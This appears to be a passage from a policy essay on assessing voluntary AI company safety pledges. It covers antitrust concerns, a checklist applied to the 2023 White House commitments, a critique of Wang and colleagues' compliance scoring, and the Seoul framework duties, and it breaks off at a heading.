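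The hard cases lie in between. Alder and Birch might agree on a safety test that every model must pass before release, which might delay a product by three months. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies should have presented their plans as joint safety work, with any delay as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint project. His argument could justify a delay while companies carry out a shared test. It is less convincing for a general promise to improve models more slowly, because the restriction is then the main purpose.

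Shared tests also carry a risk, because a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model may pass it, as aicentral observes in *The “Safety” Cartel*. An assessor should therefore check who writes the test and whether smaller developers have a say.

### The dispute over a waiver

Accounts differ on how much the AI companies were asking for. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Miller says those conversations were about joint limits on the pace of development, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

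Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, say that companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety. Existing law can allow joint safety work and still prohibit an agreement on speed, which is the part Amodei called legally challenging, so their view contradicts his less directly than it seems to. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is also consistent with this reading of the law, if he meant only work that OpenAI could do alone or lawfully share.

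Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the two could protect them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, although other senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

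The companies have a reasonable complaint about uncertainty. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

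Guidance would not fully solve the problem. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't currently intend to sue them, but their customers could still sue. Protection from private lawsuits generally has to come from Congress. An existing statute on joint research can reduce the damages, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial. A waiver from an American regulator also would not bind European authorities.

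### Too vague to score, but enough for a lawsuit

"We need to pace the frontier" is almost useless as a pledge. To score it, an assessor would have to know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, how much slower it meant to go and for how long. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei describing a global speed limit as a change from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Two assessors could look at the same year of releases and disagree about whether a company had made that change.

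A court would probably refuse to enforce such words as a contract, for much the same reason, but section 1 does not require enforceable terms. If two bakers agree to "go easy on each other" and both then bake less bread, they may have an unlawful agreement even though neither could say exactly how many loaves it allows. Vague words still help a defendant, because rivals can hardly commit to a common plan if none of them knows what it requires.

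By contrast, an outsider can ask whether the promised evaluators have started work and what access they have. The promises on evaluators also create little antitrust risk, because they leave each company free to build and release what it likes. An assessor can therefore score these promises and leave the remarks about speed unscored, without waiting for the court to decide whether those remarks were an agreement.

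## Reading a pledge for its purpose and form

An assessor needs to know a pledge's purpose before judging whether it succeeded, and then has to read its wording closely to see what it requires. For example, an assessor can find out whether Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in, as promised, but whether the promise worked depends on its aim. Evaluators who can't publish their findings are of little use if the aim was to warn the public about dangerous models, though confidential reports might do just as well as public ones if it was to help the companies catch their own mistakes.

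### What a pledge may be for

AI pledges commonly have one or more of five purposes, and signatories to the same text may not share them.

- *Coordinating rivals.* Companies do together what each would be afraid to do alone, such as delaying a release for extra tests. The pledge succeeds if companies hold back that would otherwise have gone ahead.
- *Informing outsiders.* The pledge succeeds if people outside the company learn something they can use. A long report that leaves out the failed tests is a failure, even if it comes out on time.
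- *Reassuring the public.* A company may be satisfied if people trust it more. For everyone else, the pledge succeeds only if the trust is deserved, so that people come to trust careful developers more than careless ones.
- *Preparing or delaying a law.* A pledge prepares a law if legislators later adopt a rule that companies have tried out, as California did with safety frameworks. It delays one if legislators postpone a bill because the companies seem to have the problem in hand.
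- *Gaining an advantage over competitors.* The pledge succeeds if it costs rivals more than it costs the signatory, or if customers prefer companies that have signed.

A pledge that delays a law or handicaps a rival may be a success for the company but a loss for the public, so assessors should say whose success they are measuring.

### Working out the purpose

Four kinds of evidence help show what a pledge is for, and the commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 illustrate all four.

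The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the July text, calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and says the companies intend to keep them until regulation covers substantially the same issues. Taken at face value, the pledge was a stopgap. But the White House published that explanation, and the companies may have had other aims.

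The Biden administration asked for the commitments. For the second round in September, the commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff convened the companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A pledge that officials request probably serves one of their purposes, though companies sometimes suggest what to request.

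The White House's fact sheet for the July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, says that the administration was also developing an executive order and pursuing bipartisan legislation. The companies therefore had reason to expect rules whether or not they signed, and could have hoped to shape those rules or make them seem less urgent. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was not yet clear whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. President Biden signed his executive order that October, so the pledge did not prevent executive action. Congress passed no comparable law while he was in office, but it passes few of the bills before it, so this is weak evidence that the pledge hindered legislation.

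The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies already did this before releasing their models. If a pledge mostly repeats existing practice, its main purpose is unlikely to be changing what the signatories do. It may be meant to reassure the public, to stop signatories from abandoning the practice or to set an example for other companies.

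Repeating an existing plan can still be useful in a bargain. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Charles Lipson (1991) discusses the American missiles in Turkey, which became part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He thinks the American government timed its assurance about the missiles to make the wider settlement easier for the Soviet Union to accept. He disagrees with those who argue that the missiles were not really part of the deal because the United States would soon have removed them anyway. A company can likewise offer a government something it had already decided to do, and the government may reasonably value having the decision made public.

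The July pledge also seems to have been meant to help companies coordinate. It included a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. They must have been planning it before the announcement. Ee and O'Brien suggest that the White House's support for sharing information may have eased worries about antitrust law.

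### Benefit is not proof of motive

A company's gain from a pledge does not by itself show why it signed. Suppose Alder already employs outside auditors and proposes that every developer promise to do the same. Birch has none and would have to spend millions to comply, which would benefit Alder. Alder may have proposed the pledge to gain that advantage. But if it hired its auditors because it thought unaudited models were dangerous, it would want Birch to have them too, and it would benefit just as much.

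Other evidence can help to separate these explanations. Alder might support audits strict enough to burden itself, or it might lobby privately against a law requiring them. It might keep its auditors after Birch refused to sign, or quietly let them go. The FTC chairman's suspicion of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together is a good reason to look for such evidence, but not a substitute for it. Without that evidence, an assessor should report who gained and leave the motive open. Companies often have several motives, and a pledge made for selfish reasons can still protect people.

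### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe the form of an international commitment along three dimensions:

- *Obligation* is how far the parties are legally bound, so that others can judge their conduct under the rules and procedures of law.
- *Precision* is how clearly the text defines what the parties must do, may do and must not do.
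- *Delegation* is how much authority the parties give to others, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a text can rank high on one and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is legally binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not legally binding. The Sherman Act is binding but vague, and American courts have had to work out what counts as a restraint of trade.

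The Sherman Act shows that vague wording can work well if someone other than the parties has the authority to interpret it. Without such delegation, as Abbott and colleagues observe, the parties usually interpret vague rules for themselves. With most AI pledges, which are non-binding and often vague, the company that made the promise also decides what it meant.

None of these dimensions measures a pledge's depth, which is how far it departs from what signatories would do anyway. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 is precise but changes nothing, whereas "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40 if they take "slowly" to mean that. Similarly, a promise to run at least one safety test on every model is precise and nearly worthless. Abbott and colleagues also leave compliance out of their definition. If a text had to work to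 count as strong in form, nobody could test whether a stronger form makes a text work better.

### The case for informal pledges, and against them

Lipson argues that governments choose informal agreements for four main reasons: they are quick to make, they can stay out of public view, they avoid the politics of ratification, and they are easy to change or abandon. Formal treaties can take much longer to negotiate. According to his notes, the 1963 test ban took eight years and SALT II took seven. By comparison, Vice President Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, and the White House had its first seven sets of commitments by July.

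Flexibility matters when nobody yet knows what the rule should be. *Stable Agreements* describes how the prospect of radical change with advanced AI is a reason to agree on terms beforehand but also makes it harder to know which terms to choose. A fixed list of tests from 2023 would have missed some abilities that models have gained since. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* saw voluntary commitments as a good first step, partly because policymakers could see prototypes of possible rules in action.

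Low visibility is a plausible explanation for the unpublished August 2026 framework for government review, but not for the 2023 commitments, which the companies made in front of the world's press. The companies publicly staked their reputations, as governments do when they sign a treaty, but the informal text left them free to withdraw.

That freedom is also the main reason to object to informality. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, asks how parties without binding commitments can deal with the risk that one of them will stop cooperating and claim that circumstances have changed. AI developers can make that claim every few months, often truthfully. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that governments leave monitoring and dispute procedures out of their agreements, since international law already gives them few ways to make a promise believable. Chris Painter of METR,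 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly told the publication Transformer that the field would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

Abbott and colleagues consider no form inherently better than the others. An informal text suits a coordination problem, such as choosing a shared format for reporting security flaws. It is a poor choice when a developer would gain from cheating and the cheating would go unnoticed, as with a limit on hidden training.

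### A checklist, applied to the July 2023 text

An assessor can see what a pledge requires by asking the questions below about each sentence. The last column gives the answers for the White House's July text as a whole.

| Item | What to ask | July 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Does the company say it "will" act, that it "should", or that it "aims" to? | Mostly firm ("commit to", "will"); only "work toward" for sharing information |
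| Duty-holder | Which company has to act? | Every signatory, on the same terms |
| Beneficiary | Whom is the promise meant to help, and who may complain? | Users and the public; nobody has a stated right to complain |
| Trigger | What event starts the duty? | Often a major public release of a model above the industry frontier |
| Date | By when must the company act? | Commitments take effect at once; no deadlines |
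| Reporting | What must the company publish? | Reports on significant new models; no report on how it is keeping the commitments |
| Reviewer | Who checks, and with what access? | Nobody |
| Conditions on rivals | Does a rival's refusal or breach end the duty? | None |
| Amendment and exit | How can the company change the promise or leave? | Companies intend to continue until similar regulation is in force; no procedure for changing or leaving |

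"Will" normally announces an act, "aim" only an attempt, and "should" may describe good practice without promising it. But a firm verb adds little if what follows it is vague. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, among other things, and an assessor can't tell how much of either would be enough. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general are meaningful. The third commitment is much better. In it, the companies promise to limit access to unreleased *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, to staff whose jobs require it. An auditor could check the list of people who have access against their job descriptions.

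Small words can also weaken a promise. The companies committed to offering bounties, contests or prizes to people who report flaws in their AI systems, *or* to including those systems in an existing bounty programme. The text doesn't specify which flaws must qualify. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that even a programme that excludes many problems with the models arguably complies.

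The trigger for watermarking has no deadline, which is a different weakness. Companies agreed to develop watermarks, or another way of tracing audio and images to the AI that made them, and to apply them to systems introduced *after* the watermarking system was ready. A company could take years to develop one, and none of the systems it released in the meantime would need a watermark.

The checklist covers only what a text contains, so an assessor should also look for what is missing. Ee and O'Brien found that the commitments do not specify how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model, or when a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A company could discover that its model helps amateurs make a pathogen, describe the tests in a report and release the model anyway, without breaking the commitment on testing. The introduction to the July text describes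 a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the eight commitments sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The Seoul commitments filled this gap the following year with risk thresholds.

The companies promised to draw on independent experts for red-teaming. These experts look for flaws in a model but have no role in checking whether the company has kept its other promises.

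### Which models the commitments covered

Both 2023 texts begin with a scope clause, which limits every commitment that mentions particular models. The July clause covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model people could use on the day of the announcement. It named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explained that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

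When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold for covered models from the industry frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This was probably because newcomers such as Adobe and Salesforce were unlikely to surpass GPT-4 soon, so the July wording would have given them few duties concerning their own models.

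To illustrate the difference, suppose capability can be measured on a single scale, although neither text provides one. On the day Alder and Birch sign, Alder's best model scores 100, the highest in the industry, and Birch's scores 60.

| New model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Birch releases a model that scores 80 | Not covered | Covered |
| Birch releases a model that scores 110 | Covered | Covered |
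| Alder releases a smaller, cheaper model that scores 90 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Alder reaches 150, then Birch releases a model that scores 110 | Covered only if "current" means the day of signing | Covered |

The last row depends on what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and over time almost every leading model passes it. If it refers to the day of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company that is always slightly behind the leader never has a model in scope. The list of named models supports the first reading but does not rule out the second.

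Among the July signatories, the change matters most for companies that were behind the frontier. Meta had released Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, three days before the July announcement. A successor that beat Llama 2 but not GPT-4 would have fallen outside the July scope but inside the September one. The September text does not say whether it also applies to the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues avoided this question in their scoring by assessing each company's flagship model, whichever text the company had signed.

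The September wording covered more models but loosened some of the duties. In July, companies had promised that their red-teaming would give significant attention to a list of dangers, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. In September they promised this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House also added that red-teaming and information-sharing should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The exception for contracts is harder to justify than the one for the law, because companies write their own contracts. A developer could cite a promise of confidentiality to a customer as its reason for not sharing a discovery about a dangerous model.

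### The 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse

In September 2024 the Biden administration brokered a narrower pledge, on sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, including images made with AI. White House (2024) lists three promises and names the companies behind each:

1. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI would source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from such images.
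2. The same companies except Common Crawl would test their models repeatedly during development to guard against producing such images.
3. Those five would also remove nude images from training datasets, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

Wang and colleagues consider this pledge better targeted than the 2023 commitments, and it does match duties to companies better. Common Crawl, which ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* describes as a repository of data gathered from the open internet, promised only what a supplier of data can do. In 2023, by contrast, companies that mostly did not develop models had promised to protect model weights. Because the pledge names companies, readers can also see which ones are missing. Google and Meta both develop large models, but neither made any of these three promises.

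Wang and colleagues also cite Meta and Microsoft as having different obligations to suit their different platforms. The word "obligations" is too generous, because the passages they seem to have in mind are mostly descriptions of what the companies were already doing, not pledges. Meta "continues to prohibit" the promotion of services that generate abusive images, and Microsoft "is partnering" with a charity to remove such images from its search results. In the same list, Snap "commits to" strengthening its reporting processes, which is a pledge, though it doesn't specify how.

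The 2024 text is no better than its predecessor on the rest of the checklist. It has no deadlines or reviewer, and it doesn't require companies to report on what they have done. It mentions transparency reports by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, but those concern a separate set of commitments called Safety by Design. The third promise is the most concrete, since somebody with access to a dataset could look for nude images in it, but each company decides when removing them is appropriate. A company that left them in could say that its model needed them. That might be true of a medical model, and it would be hard to disprove for any other.

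A promise that included the missing details could be short. Alder could write that by 31 March it will remove nude images from the training data of every model that generates pictures, except models sold only to hospitals. It could add that a named auditor with access to the data will publish the result by 30 June, and that Alder will give 90 days' public notice before changing the promise.

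## Scoring compliance: the 2023 White House commitments

The 2023 White House commitments set no deadlines and name no auditor, so an assessor first has to decide what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues did this for all eight commitments and published their reasons for every score. Readers can therefore check the scoring, and parts of it need correcting.

### From eight commitments to 480 scores

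Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. For example, the three indicators for protecting model weights are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators took 480 judgments, each worth one point or none.

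The evidence consists only of what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. The researchers read technical reports, policies and blog posts, then sent a standard query about each company and indicator to Perplexity, an AI search service, to find pages they had missed. The flagship models they judged included OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

Two of the four researchers independently scored every indicator and gave a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, all four discussed the score and agreed on a final one. They also refined the criteria when disagreements revealed unclear wording.

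### One vague promise, from text to score

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The White House text doesn't define "empowering". Wang and colleagues decided that a company must explicitly mention such a team and give it enough resources and authority to monitor and address risks such as bias and misinformation.

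Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Google's team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launched. Inflection had authorised its safety team to block malicious users and introduce safeguards. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee but scored zero because its documents did not mention a trust and safety team. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and Apple a Responsible AI team, but neither company had published evidence that its trust and safety staff had any particular power.

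This is a reasonable reading of a vague promise, but other readings are possible. An assessor who cared less about a team's name might have given OpenAI the point if its committee could stop a product launch. The evidence for Inflection's point is a document the company wrote in 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. The document shows that Inflection's safety team had authority when it was written, but not that the team still had it at the end of 2024.

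### The results for 2024

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged about 45%, though the first group may have had better practices before it signed.

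Every company got the point for reporting what its model can do, which companies already want to advertise. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which required a lasting educational programme covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had started a $2 million fund for AI education, but it did not qualify because they described it as improving understanding only of AI's capabilities.

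These scores describe 2024, and nobody appears to have rescored the eight commitments since. Newer studies measure other things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14, but neither had signed the White House commitments, so their low scores don't show that they broke them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' written safety policies. On sharing test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%, partly because it only "aims" to inform the authorities about dangerous models. These percentages measure how much a company promises, so one that scores well could still break its commitments.

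### How often the scorers agreed

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but some of it would have happened by chance. If each scorer had awarded points at random 53% of the time, both would have awarded the point in about 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both would have withheld it in about 22% (0.47 × 0.47), so they would have agreed about half the time.

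A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

This figure is an estimate based on the 53% from the final scores, because the study doesn't report how often each scorer awarded a point in the first round. By a widely used rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 indicates moderate agreement, and substantial agreement starts at 0.61.

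The final scores are probably more reliable than the first round because four people discussed each of the 117 disagreements. But the disagreements averaged about seven indicators per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic (80.0%) is one indicator behind OpenAI and one ahead of Google (76.7%), so their order means very little. Differences in judgment are much less likely to explain the 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple.

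The study's conclusions also differ from those of outsiders. In July 2024 Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounty, including a point for extending it to model issues, and cited a 2023 document. OpenAI could have changed the programme after July 2024, but a 2023 document can't show that. The two assessments agree that Microsoft and Meta had not shown that they tested whether their models could copy themselves.

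### Points for promises that did not apply

Watermarking has the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92%, but Wang and colleagues gave half the companies the full four points by default because their flagship models or systems did not generate images or audio. The other eight companies averaged about 84%.

Inflection scored 11 of 30, or 37%, and four of those points were for watermarking, although its model produced only text. Without those four indicators, it scored 7 of 26, or 27%. Adobe also scored 11 of 30, but it earned its watermarking points with a system that records where images and other files came from. The two companies therefore have the same published score, even though Adobe had documented a larger share of what it could be expected to do.

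The last column of this table leaves out the watermarking indicators that did not apply. Amazon had only one of these, because its flagship model generates images but not audio.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Published score | Score without inapplicable watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 73% |
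| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 66% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50% | 42% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% | 35% |
| Adobe | 11 | 37% | 37% |
| Stability AI | 11 | 37% | 37% |
| Inflection | 11 | 37% | 27% |
| Palantir | 11 | 37% | 27% |
| Scale AI | 11 | 37% | 27% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | 13% |

The correction lowers the average to about 48%. It hardly affects the companies at the top, but it moves Adobe and Stability AI ahead of Cohere. For a company that makes no images, "not applicable" is a more accurate score on watermarking than a point or a zero. The default point has some justification, since the company hasn't broken its promise, but it hasn't done anything to keep it either.

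### Two averages for protecting model weights

Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points across three indicators. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two points each, and Amazon and Google got one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 17%.

The higher figure, 22.9% (11 out of 48), includes three points for Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the detailed scores because it doesn't develop frontier models. But according to the study, eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero on this commitment, and no company got full marks. Both statements are true only if Palantir got no points, so 17% is the figure to quote.

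Palantir's three points also help explain why the overall average is 53% in the full paper but 52% in the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues. The detailed scores add up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%. The company totals in the text add up to 252, or 52.5%, because they leave out those three points and one for Scale AI.

Counting Palantir as zero makes the numbers consistent, but the method would still be inconsistent, because Palantir would get four points for having no images to watermark and none for having no frontier model to protect. Meta's zero should also be read with care, because the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3, so the commitment applied to them only until Meta released the model.

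### How splitting a promise changes the score

Companies could keep the promise on bug bounties either by starting a new programme or by extending an old one. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta got this score for extending existing programmes, and Inflection got it for starting a new one. Inflection could not have earned the other point because it had no earlier programme to extend.

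If either option is enough, as the wording suggests, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise. The average rises from 34% to 50%.

The number of indicators also determines how much each commitment counts towards the total. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators, while rewarding reports of flaws has two. If all eight commitments count equally, Microsoft overtakes Google, by 74% to 72%. The White House never ranked the commitments, so either weighting is reasonable, but an assessor should check whether a result depends on the choice.

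### What a zero means

A zero means only that there was not enough public evidence, and some companies got one because their disclosures were too vague. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming, because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to other companies, but neither clearly stated that it protected its own models in the same way.

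The companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A score of zero on that commitment is evidence of a breach if the commitment covered the model in question, but a zero on any of the other seven shows only that evidence is missing. *Silent Updates* (2026), a more recent scorecard of what AI companies disclose, similarly warns that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

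The ranking is different for public reporting alone. Anthropic got all seven points, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia got six each. OpenAI, which came first overall, got five. Wang and colleagues found no comprehensive account of o1's limitations and no statement of what people should use it for.

They defend their use of public evidence partly as a matter of fairness, since the companies made these commitments in public, had spoken in favour of transparency, and could each improve their score by publishing more. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which presents an index of pluralism in AI, makes a practical argument. It credits only practices for which there is public evidence, because this limits the scorers' discretion and lets outsiders audit the result.

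Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights. So other companies could probably disclose more without putting their models at risk. This is a good reason to ask companies to publish more, but a lack of disclosure doesn't show that a company broke its commitment. The scores are best read as a measure of how much compliance the companies had documented.

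A point can also make a company look better than it is. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it.

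Companies can judge their own compliance more generously than outside assessors do. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the commitments without specifying that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta counted published material about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Anthropic's web page on its commitments is more useful to an assessor because it lists each promise next to what the company did about it, so an outsider can dispute a particular claim without first searching for the evidence.

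### Summit pledges on a three-point scale

Governments also make promises that nobody can enforce, including at G7 summits. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020) explains that the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on how members are meeting their priority summit commitments. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment.

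The middle score is useful for AI pledges. On a yes-or-no scale, Salesforce, which ran 19 exercises, gets the same "no" as Palantir, which said nothing about red-teaming. On a three-point scale, Salesforce could get a 0 for partial compliance. The scale could also reflect the conflict between Meta's work with child-safety groups and its encryption.

However, an assessor would have to decide how to score a company that publishes nothing. A score of −1 would treat it like a company that had openly broken its commitments, while a 0 would credit it with work it may not have done. A separate "no evidence" category would avoid both mistakes.

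Older notes by the G7 Research Group describe several stages towards full compliance, including providing money and starting or changing programmes. A member complies fully once it has "substantially achieved" the commitment's goal. Wang and colleagues mostly ask whether a company took a particular step, which is easier to establish. The G7 test is closer to what people want from a promise, but it is hard to apply to a goal like "protecting children", and a government may miss a goal for reasons outside its control.

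This scale runs from −100% to +100%, so its averages are easy to misread. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Assessments, Overall and by Issue, 1996-2002* (2003) gives the total for 2001–02 as +49.5%, which is about three quarters of the way from the worst possible score to the best. It doesn't mean that members kept half their promises. The +12.8% for 1997–98 is slightly above the midpoint, although it looks dismal.

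In an overall table from the group's director, John Kirton, members averaged +0.49, equivalent to about 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The United Kingdom scored highest at +0.66 and Russia lowest at +0.24. AI companies scored 53%, but that figure was calculated differently. The Toronto group gives partial credit and scores only a selection of commitments, while Wang and colleagues scored every commitment and gave no partial credit. The higher average therefore doesn't show that governments keep their word better than AI companies.

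### Grades against the assessors' own standards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures how safely companies behave, regardless of what they have promised. The latest edition, published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

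Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. They gave each company one grade per area and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

| Company | Score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
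| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. The institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed, although they can for the White House scores.

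An expert panel can recognise that a safety policy is weak even if the company follows it perfectly, whereas scoring companies only against their promises rewards those that promise little. But a low grade in the index is not evidence of a broken promise. Mistral, for example, came last but never signed the White House commitments. It told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is somewhat persuasive for indicators such as preventing users from removing safeguards, but much less so for whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy.

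The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company could decline to do either without breaking a promise or making its models less safe.

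Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute left the protection of model weights out of its grades, because it decided that companies publish too little about their security spending for anyone to assess it. The grades therefore don't penalise a company for keeping its defences secret, but readers also can't tell from them if a company has none. With the zeros in the White House study, readers can at least see where to ask for evidence.

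## Judging late, partial and rewritten promises

The 2023 White House commitments set no deadlines, so no company could be late in keeping them. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a deadline for signatories to publish their policies. Some met it, some published late or in part, and some have published nothing. Several have also rewritten their policies, so an assessor has to decide which version to hold them to.

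### What the Seoul signatories owed

The sixteen original signatories each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. "Safety framework" is the Seoul text's name for a frontier safety policy. Under the text preserved by AGORA, each company has to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. Outsiders are supposed to be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

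Every signatory promised to publish a policy by a known date. The promise not to develop or deploy a model applies only if the company cannot make that model safe enough, so some signatories may never have had an occasion to break it. But each company sets its own safety thresholds, and if it publishes no policy, outsiders have no thresholds to check its models against. Failing to publish therefore also makes it harder to tell whether the company has kept the second promise.

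### Who has published

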